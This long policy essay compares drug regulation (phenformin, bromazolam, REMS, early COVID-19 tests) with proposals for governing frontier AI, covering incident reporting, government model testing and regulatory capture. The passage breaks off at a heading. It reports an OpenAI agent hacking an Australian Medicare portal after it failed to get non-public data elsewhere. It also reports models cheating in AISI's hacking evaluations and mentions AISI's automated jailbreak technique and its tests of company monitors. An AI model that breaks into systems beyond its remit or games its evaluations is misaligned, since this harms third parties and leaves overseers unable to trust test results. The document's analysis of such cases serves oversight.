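In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend a drug's approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The secretary must find an "imminent hazard to the public health" and can't delegate the decision, so the FDA's scientists and commissioner can only recommend a suspension.

The first emergency suspension was of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. In October 1976, the FDA's advisers unanimously recommended removing it from the market. A consumer group petitioned for an emergency suspension on 22 April 1977. The US health secretary issued the order on 25 July, 94 days later, and gave doctors and patients another 90 days before general sales ended.

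Seven doctors and six patients sued to keep phenformin on the market, but Judge Corcoran refused to block its suspension in *Memorandum and Order*. The FDA's drug bureau had estimated that the drug was killing between 4 and 60 people a month, and that ordinary withdrawal could take 6 to 12 months. On those figures, between 12 and 180 people died while officials considered the emergency petition. Their review was faster than the ordinary process but still slow for an emergency.

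The secretary had considered how severe and likely the harm would be during an ordinary withdrawal, whether that process would probably end in removal anyway, what sudden removal would do to current patients, and whether anything milder would work. Corcoran accepted these criteria and held that serious harm was "imminent" if it was likely to occur before the ordinary process could finish, rejecting the argument that the word meant a sudden crisis. Corcoran also held that disagreement among respectable scientists did not make the decision arbitrary. US officials could have answered the same questions about Fable 5, which would have shown whether they had considered a smaller restriction than a complete shutdown.

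The phenformin case later became a numerical benchmark. In the 1980s, Health Secretary Margaret Heckler considered suspending phenylbutazone, an anti-inflammatory drug that could cause fatal blood disorders. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that she refused because the estimated death rate from those disorders was below the range found unacceptable for phenformin. AI regulators have no comparable count of deaths per million users, so they would find it harder to treat cases consistently.

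Withdrawing a drug's approval is also separate from recalling stock already in pharmacies. The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, biological products such as vaccines, and controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse), but not of most ordinary medicines. Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA Official Laments to Congress* recounts how the head of the FDA's drug centre, Patrizia Cavazzoni, confirmed this to a House subcommittee after contaminated eye drops had blinded some patients. Manufacturers usually agree to a recall when the FDA asks, but they decide when to carry it out.

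In March 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter introduced the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, which would extend the recall power to all drugs. Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026) doesn't list it among the FDA bills that had advanced by early August.

### Temporary bans on new street drugs

Another agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), deals with substances that nobody has submitted for approval. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) explains that permanently controlling a substance can take years, so Congress lets the DEA temporarily put one in Schedule I, the strictest category, after 30 days' notice. The DEA has to consider three factors instead of the usual eight: the pattern of abuse, its extent and the risk to public health. The order lasts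 up to two years, with a possible one-year extension, and nobody can challenge it in court.

The DEA's temporary bans have a lower standard of evidence and an expiry date, which on paper is close to what an AI regulator might want, but they can still take a long time to issue. The order on bromazolam, a sedative sold in fake prescription pills, appears in DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026). American police first encountered the drug in 2016, and reports rose sharply from 2021. The DEA told the health department in June 2024 that it planned a temporary ban, and the department replied two weeks later that it had no objection.

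Nearly a year passed before the DEA asked the department to update that answer. The DEA published its notice in December 2025 and could have issued the order from 14 January 2026, but did not issue it until 16 March. The required notice period accounts for only 30 days of the 21 months between the first letter and the ban, so the agency's internal delays, whatever caused them, held up the ban much more than the legal procedure did.

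The DEA knew of 259 overdose cases involving bromazolam, 201 of them fatal. Testing also found fentanyl, an opioid much more dangerous than bromazolam, in 202 of the 259 cases, so the number of deaths doesn't show how much harm the delay caused. At least four deaths involved bromazolam and no other psychoactive substance. A ban also can't remove a drug from circulation while illegal laboratories keep making it.

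Chemists can evade a ban on one substance by slightly altering the molecule, much as an attacker rewords a blocked request. In February 2018, the DEA responded with a two-year ban on a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. The class includes thousands of substances, many with unknown effects. Critics object that it covers harmless ones and leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* describes how Congress repeatedly extended the ban and then made it permanent. Because the ban would otherwise have expired, elected legislators had to decide whether to keep it.

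The table compares the four cases. The starting dates aren't strictly comparable, since each marks the first formal sign that a product might have to be withdrawn.

| Product | First formal sign | End of legal sale, or ban | Time | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Advisers' vote, October 1976 | October 1977 | 12 months | Health secretary |
| Vioxx | Trial result, 2000 | September 2004 | About 4 years | Merck |
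| Makena | Failed trial, March 2019 | April 2023 | 4 years | FDA |
| Bromazolam | DEA letter, June 2024 | March 2026 | 21 months | DEA |

### Restricted distribution

Since 2007, the FDA has been able to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for drugs that are too dangerous for ordinary sale but useful enough to keep available (21 U.S.C. § 355-1). The strictest versions limit a drug to trained doctors, certified pharmacies and registered patients, sometimes with a laboratory test each time the drug is dispensed. They resemble trusted-access schemes for AI models, except that a public agency sets the conditions.

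The FDA can set safety rules for a drug and have the manufacturer run the programme that applies them. For isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, patients who could become pregnant need regular negative pregnancy tests before a pharmacy can supply it. The companies that sell the drug maintain the system that records the tests and authorises each supply, so the FDA doesn't have to approve each of the hundreds of thousands of prescriptions itself.

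A company's mistake can deny people a drug that the FDA wants them to have. In December 2021, the isotretinoin manufacturers moved to a new computer system, and many patients and pharmacists couldn't access it. Patients missed treatment even though their own risk hadn't changed.

Some manufacturers used their safety programmes against competitors. A company developing a generic needs samples of the original drug to show that the two work in the same way. Celgene, which sold the cancer drugs Thalomid and Revlimid, cited its safety programme when it refused to supply samples to Mylan, a generic manufacturer. Thalidomide does cause birth defects, but Mylan could have handled the samples under the same precautions. The 2007 law already forbade companies to use these restrictions to block generic drugs, but it gave generic manufacturers no easy way to enforce the ban.

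Since December 2019, under what is now section 355-2, a generic developer that can't buy samples on reasonable terms can sue, and a court can order the sale and award money. An AI developer that runs its own list of trusted users could similarly refuse access to a rival security firm and call the refusal a precaution. The drug cases suggest that a rule against such refusals needs to give the excluded firm a quick remedy.

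### The COVID-19 tests of early 2020

Approval rules can do serious harm when a product is urgently needed. American hospital laboratories normally develop many of their own tests without FDA review. On 4 February 2020, the health secretary's emergency declaration for COVID-19 tests meant that laboratories needed FDA authorisation. The FDA authorised a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that day, but many public laboratories found that a faulty component made it unusable.

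University and hospital laboratories had their own tests but had to wait for approval to use them. On 29 February, the FDA let qualified laboratories start testing while they prepared their applications. In the 25 days before that, the country had very little testing as the virus spread. The CDC's faulty kits caused much of the shortage, but the approval rule stopped other laboratories from making up for it.

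The FDA then made the opposite mistake. In mid-March it allowed companies to sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without its prior review. Many inaccurate tests reached the market, and the agency tightened the rule in early May. A faster process with light checks might have avoided both mistakes. When the government took Mythos 5 offline, network defenders were in a similar position to the hospital laboratories, because the restriction also withheld a tool for protecting people.

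### Should AI have its own FDA?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government grants or refuses a licence based partly on the results. Such a system works best when officials can say what the product is, which harms to test for and who is responsible for it.

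Carpenter and Ezell think advanced AI fits these conditions poorly. A pill is the same for every patient, but a developer can update a model each week, and customers can connect it to new tools. Nobody can list all the possible harms in advance or give them reliable probabilities. Harm can also spread from one system to others, and several companies may contribute to a single product. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether. They expect that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make it more workable.

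AI misuse is harder to test for than the effects of a drug, because attackers study a model's safeguards to find ways round them. A drug trial measures what happens when people take a medicine as directed, without an adversary trying to get round the test. A regulator relying on the pre-release tests of Fable 5 would probably have approved the model, despite the weakness that Amazon soon found.

Supporters answer that approval gives companies a stronger motive to test well. The AI Now Institute argues that large technology firms treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the FDA cannot sell its drug. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador (2024) recommends that governments seriously consider an approval system and take several preparatory steps before applying it to the most advanced models.

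Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no existing US agency has the power to run an approval system for AI. Courts now expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of major economic or political importance, so an agency couldn't safely stretch an old law to cover AI. Mark and Scher think a well-drafted approval law could survive in court, but they worry that the usual rulemaking procedures would be too slow for the technology.

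The idea of approving AI models like drugs came close to official policy in 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, wanted companies to release a model only once it was "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today*. David Sacks replied that Chinese and other models would soon have advanced hacking abilities too, so the country should strengthen its own computer systems instead of restricting American companies. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal* reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played down Hassett's remarks inside the administration. The order Trump signed in June made early review voluntary.

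Sacks had a point about foreign models. An American approval rule could stop a company from selling access in the United States, but it couldn't stop someone from downloading an open model made elsewhere, just as the FDA's rules didn't keep bromazolam out of fake pills. Approval would still have some use, because the most capable models may be available only through companies that would obey the rule.

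Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, revived the proposal in October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He wants companies to prove to a regulator that a model is safe before releasing it. He said convincing the FDA about a new drug costs around a billion dollars and thought AI should face at least that kind of requirement, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*).

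Anthropic could afford that, but a university laboratory or a new competitor couldn't. The delay might matter more than the money. If Anthropic had submitted Mythos Preview in April 2026 for a ten-month review, it would have received a decision in February 2027, after finishing at least two newer versions. An AI agency would need to review models in weeks, with much less evidence than the FDA gets from trials that last years.

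Opponents also fear delay and political abuse. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that FDA approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies the government disliked. The risk depends partly on how Congress designs the agency. A drug company can point to published grounds for withdrawal and ask for a hearing, while Anthropic received an unpublished letter and had to obey it the same evening.

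By July, the debate was moving towards a body like FINRA, which oversees brokers without approving each trade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. Such a body could cope with frequent changes to an AI model more easily than one like the FDA. But unless it could also block a release, it would lose the FDA's main advantage, which is that a company has to produce its evidence before the public takes the risk.

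## Information and technical skill on each side

The FDA receives a company's trial results before it lets the company sell a drug. No agency has comparable records of how people use an AI model, because the conversations are on the developer's servers.

| | Developer | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Sees them for as long as it stores them | Sees them only if the developer supplies them |
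| Patterns across sessions and accounts | Can search its own service | Sees what developers report |
| The same person's use of other companies' models | Usually can't see it | Can ask several companies |
| Intelligence and police records | Has them only if officials share them | May have them, often in separate departments |
| What happens off the service | Hears from victims, partners or the press | Hears from victims and police, and can compel answers |

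*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks for which only a model's developer can take primary responsibility. Even the developer often can't monitor requests to an open model.

Ball also warns that companies sharing safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so a government or private intermediary may have to pass it on. Anthropic did share traces of the 2025 hacking campaign with rivals, so some sharing is possible, but routine sharing could reveal much more. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a customer of one company does something 100 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. The chance that this customer is an attacker is then about 1 percent, far too low to justify a ban. The same person does something equally suspicious at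 a second company, which also calculates 1 percent. If the two signs are independent, anyone who knew of both would put the chance at about 50 percent. But they would first have to link the two accounts to the same person, which a careful attacker tries to prevent.

An agency's advantages are also smaller in practice than they look in the table, because officials can't make much use of a power to compel answers until they know what to ask about. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the police knew the attacker's history and OpenAI knew about her conversations, but neither knew enough to ask the other.

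### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards it puts on public products, and no user had misused the model. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, the agent hacked the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

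The case is still relevant to misuse by customers, because a government that learns of an incident only from the developer has the same problem no matter who caused the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Australian dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
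| OpenAI has not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI has recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email waits unread | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| Services Australia, which runs the site, confirms the flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The news reaches the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

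OpenAI may have noticed the breach somewhat before 12 August, the date by which its security team had documented it. The longest delay still probably came before anyone at the company knew. OpenAI had the records all along but searched them only after another incident in July, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can therefore store evidence of an incident for weeks without knowing it happened. The search covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) links to a report that reviewing the agents' activity was costing OpenAI more than $500,000 a day.

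The next 29 days are harder to excuse. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish investigating so it could give agencies a detailed account, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI didn't need a full account to give the most urgent warning, that strangers could make the server run their instructions without a password. Services Australia could have started fixing that flaw in August.

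The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. But the flaw was still there when Services Australia tested for it on 15 September. During the months when nothing was reported, a criminal could have found the same flaw, and any search for other intruders had to start with evidence nearly three months old.

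Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had emailed a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the email arrived. A direct line to an on-duty security team would have shortened this delay, and either side could have proposed one before the incident.

At a parliamentary inquiry hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's Jason Kwon apologised, and Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. This may well be true, but officials would need the transcripts and people able to search them to confirm it.

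### What the law makes developers report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

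The California Assembly's committee analysis describes the longer deadline differently, as 15 days from the incident itself. In the Medicare breach, that deadline would have passed in early July, before OpenAI had noticed anything.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments industry news site, reported in November 2026 that the Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets specific reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

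| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | The same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
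| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Any of these deadlines would have required OpenAI to report sooner. Counting from 12 August, a report would have been due by 15 August under a 72-hour rule, 17 August under the code's five-day rule and 27 August under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI sent its email on 10 September. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, may help more with that delay. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company looks for incidents as well as whether it reports them.

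The kinds of incident a law covers may be more important than its deadline. California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

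The committee analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. On the known facts, neither the 2025 hacking campaign nor the Medicare breach clearly meets this definition. OpenAI's decision not to refer the Tumbler Ridge attacker in June 2025 would also have fallen outside it, because nobody had been hurt yet.

The EU code's categories are broader, so a developer might have to report a serious breach that caused no injuries. But the categories still mostly cover harm that has already happened, so an agency would rarely learn about a suspicious user from these reports in time to stop an attack.

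It can also be hard to tell which companies a law covers. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and companies don't always publish how many they used. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) could identify only two such developers in late January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic wasn't on the list, although it had caught the most prominent AI hacking campaign of 2025.

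Covered companies face fines of up to $1 million per violation, CalMatters reports. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that large developers must also send the emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The Medicare agent was an internal model, the kind this duty covers, but a single break-in to a statistics website might never appear in a summary of catastrophic risks.

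The individual reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so the public will learn little from them. The emergency office must instead publish an annual summary with identifying details removed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to a State of California list of official reports. Secrecy gives companies less reason to hold back embarrassing details and hides unfixed flaws from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the office did anything useful with a report. An agency can receive good information and fail to test it, as the SEC did with the complaints about Bernard Madoff.

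### Can governments test the strongest models?

Sceptics of public regulation often argue that governments lack the skill to judge advanced AI. Ball makes the more careful argument that traditional regulators are unlikely to adapt well or quickly enough.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, is the best example of technical skill in government. It had more than 30 researchers by May 2024 and studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes AISI's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body. AISI has also published a good deal of evidence about what it can do.

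The newest evidence is the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest the institute has built. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to break into an earlier, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

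GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A model with a 78 percent success rate would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5 percent of the time, so AISI has good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into this network.

AISI has much weaker evidence about real companies. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but someone deciding whether to withdraw the public version also needs to know how easily users can get past the safeguards.

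The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has some skill at testing safeguards. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a technique AISI published in February 2026 that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI staff have also tested the monitors that AI companies use internally. This specialised work on the same safeguards that developers rely on shows that one government can evaluate frontier models, at least when developers cooperate.

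AISI's record has weak points. It had expected its Zero Energy test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026). A test that a model passes every time can't show how much better the next model is, so AISI will need a harder one. It has also found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, which makes raw scores unreliable unless staff read what the model did. Its security failed in the testing mentioned earlier, when AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and tightened its controls, but a public tester that holds dangerous models with their safeguards off can itself cause harm.

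AISI and CAISI, the American testing centre, found in joint work that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. In a separate study, AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. These comparisons are useful for access decisions because they help show what an attacker could still use after losing access to a model. If an open model is already as good, withdrawing the closed one mainly hurts its legitimate users. Developers can run such comparisons too, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, but a public tester has less to gain from a result that favours one company.

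These testers are hard to compare with the developers' own teams. OpenAI described the staff who review threats of violence only as "a small team", and Anthropic's totals for bans and appeals don't show how many people made the decisions. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff in 2025, far fewer than AISI's researchers, though the two groups did very different jobs. Developers have shown skills that no public tester has had to show, such as tracing a group of hackers across many accounts in ten days. AISI mostly measures what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, which is different from judging whether a particular user is an attacker.

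### Skilled testers and the officials who decide

A government with excellent testers can still make a poor decision if the officials in charge don't consult them or can't act on their findings. Britain has the testers but gave them no power to restrict a model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* explains that the country set up the institute to monitor risks and, unlike the EU, did not regulate the development of advanced AI. It proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced systems. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on computer security, told them to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). That was sensible advice for potential victims, but OpenAI still made every decision about access.

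The EU has concentrated more of the work in the European Commission. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This should make it easier for the people who assess the danger and those who decide to talk to each other. But strong powers don't guarantee quick action. The Commission's Grok investigation, under a different law, had lasted most of a year without a decision.

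The US Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the officials who issued the order against Fable 5. Accounts differ on what CAISI thought of the model's safeguards, and the department published no technical finding with the order, so outsiders can't tell whether its decision-makers followed their own experts. The order may therefore not have been well founded despite the evidence that CAISI is competent, and its crude design doesn't show that CAISI's testers were incompetent.

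The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider able to catch a mistake. Even a highly skilled NSA evaluator who chose a misleading test would probably be slow to notice its faults when applying it.

The Federation recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do secure work for the government, and their contracts restrict what they can do for others, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. The extra step takes time, but the Federation thinks existing contracts and facilities would keep the cost manageable.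 In an emergency, officials could restrict a model first and have a centre check the evidence within days. In the Fable 5 case, that could have produced an outside assessment well before the 18-day order ended.

Developers have the same division between experts and decision-makers. The disagreement over who made OpenAI's Tumbler Ridge decision is partly about whether executives overruled trained investigators. A company's technical knowledge improves its response only if the people who have it can influence the decision.

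Australia is trying to give its government both information about AI incidents and the technical skill to assess models. In November 2026, the government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the technical assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare breach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for agents that misbehave. Accepting it creates no reporting duty yet and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes'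 *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

The reporting duty may be easier to create than a workforce that can investigate the reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set capability requirements for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" Without them, an agency that received reports faster would still have to rely on the developer to explain what had happened.

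## Conflicts of interest, capture and political pressure

Developers and regulators may serve the wrong interests even when they have good information and skilled staff. Their critics often treat a suspicious motive as proof, so accusations against either should meet the same standard of evidence.

### Stigler's theory of regulation

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. People now call this capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

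Stigler argues that an industry can benefit from the state's power to coerce, which even the largest company lacks. An industry could use that power to obtain a cash subsidy, but new companies would enter the business and claim a share, so it often prefers rules that keep them out, hold back substitutes or fix prices. He used this argument to explain American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year.

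A rule can have a public purpose and still be shaped by competitors of the businesses it restricts. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state limited truck weights. But Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, and 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks threatened railways most. States with better roads or more farm trucks had looser limits, so the railways weren't the only influence.

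AI safety rules could similarly protect the public while benefiting the largest companies. Stan reports that more than 25 organisations feared this outcome because of the secrecy of the federal framework.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that scholars too often infer capture from who benefits. They ask anyone alleging it to provide three things:

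- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because it would increasingly take the railways' view. The letter is evidence only of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted, though critics have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

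New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this definition exceptionally demanding, since people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss concede that capture can't be fully proven even in their best American candidate, the former airline regulator. An agency can therefore put an industry's interests ahead of the public's without anyone being able to prove it, so a failed accusation doesn't show that the agency is honest.

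Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, the public loses some of the benefit of regulation but is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish or replace the regulation. They add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Abolishing an agency because of corrosive capture could give the industry the weaker regulation it wanted.

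On present evidence, the order against Fable 5 does not meet their test for capture. The order badly hurt Anthropic, so Anthropic had plainly not captured the department that issued it. A rival could have gained from the order, and some rivals had political connections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election. But the third part of the test requires evidence that a rival sought the order and helped bring it about.

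### Drug-review fees and the SEC's revolving door

Drug companies supply most of the money for the FDA's work on their products. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* puts their fees at more than 70 percent of the agency's human-drug budget in fiscal year 2025. Every five years, the FDA and the industry negotiate privately over how to use the money. The agency meets separately with patients and other members of the public.

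There is some evidence that this arrangement has favoured the companies. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that repeated renegotiation increased industry influence and led the FDA to accept weaker clinical data. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) also found the link, described earlier, between review deadlines and later safety problems.

Other findings fit capture less well. According to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, one researcher found that the fees shortened reviews and reduced the effect of a company's characteristics on how long it waited. An agency selling favours to its most powerful clients would probably have made those characteristics matter more. Media attention and wealthy patient groups were also associated with faster approvals, and patients may have good reason to want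 speed. The evidence that industry influences the general terms of review is therefore stronger than the evidence that particular companies receive favours.

An AI regulator that relied on fees would have far fewer companies to charge. If ten developers paid equal shares of 70 percent of its budget, each would supply 7 percent. Compulsory fees would stop a developer from withholding its share after an unwelcome decision, but developers could still press for easier terms whenever the fees came up for renewal.

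Another common suspicion is that officials go easy on future employers. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined this using 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. A lawyer hoping for a private job might be lenient to please law firms that defend companies against the SEC, or might prosecute harder to demonstrate skill to those firms.

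Overall, the results fit the second prediction. The working version, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), reports that 31 percent of the lawyers had left for private law firms by the end of the study. It ranks those firms by how often they defended clients against the SEC. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile rather than the median was associated with 28 percent higher damages in the cases the lawyer had handled at the SEC, and with a somewhat higher chance of charges against the chief executive. But there were signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defending firm employed more former SEC lawyers.

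The study covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer a favour by quietly dropping an investigation. This is a serious gap for anyone applying the result to AI misuse, where the most valuable favour might be never opening a case. A few years later, Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still described research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive. Banning such moves might force an agency to pay more to attract good people, and public AI testers already compete with developers for staff.

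### How AI companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with AI policy experts, none of them employed by developers of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider) came up as a channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. Most of the experts didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, which is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers against new companies. These opinions are useful history, but they predate most of the laws and orders that now matter.

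The argument that companies will capture regulators rests largely on regulators' lack of knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that officials who recognise their own ignorance turn for expertise to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 American AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, the opposite of what would be expected if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material. Universities, government bodies and civil-society groups cited more research and law.

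That is fairly good evidence against one route to capture, but little evidence about private routes, such as the calls companies made to senior officials before the Fable 5 order. Tran and colleagues also counted what commenters supplied, not what regulators believed or did as a result, and they conclude only that comments alone are an unlikely means of capture.

Birhane and colleagues identified 27 ways companies and governments can bring about capture, then found 249 instances in 100 news articles. One of the most frequent justifications was that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that the count of 249 doesn't measure how common capture is. Journalists tend to report conduct that looks improper, and the instances include disputed readings of copyright and privacy law that may never have changed a regulator's decision. Many of the instances would therefore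 fail the test Carpenter and Moss propose.

Other industries may also seek to influence AI regulation. Ball points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. They could press a central AI regulator for restrictions that protect their work, much as the railways benefited from limits on trucks. An agency that resisted pressure from every AI developer could still impose too many restrictions on behalf of these groups.

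### When politicians apply the pressure

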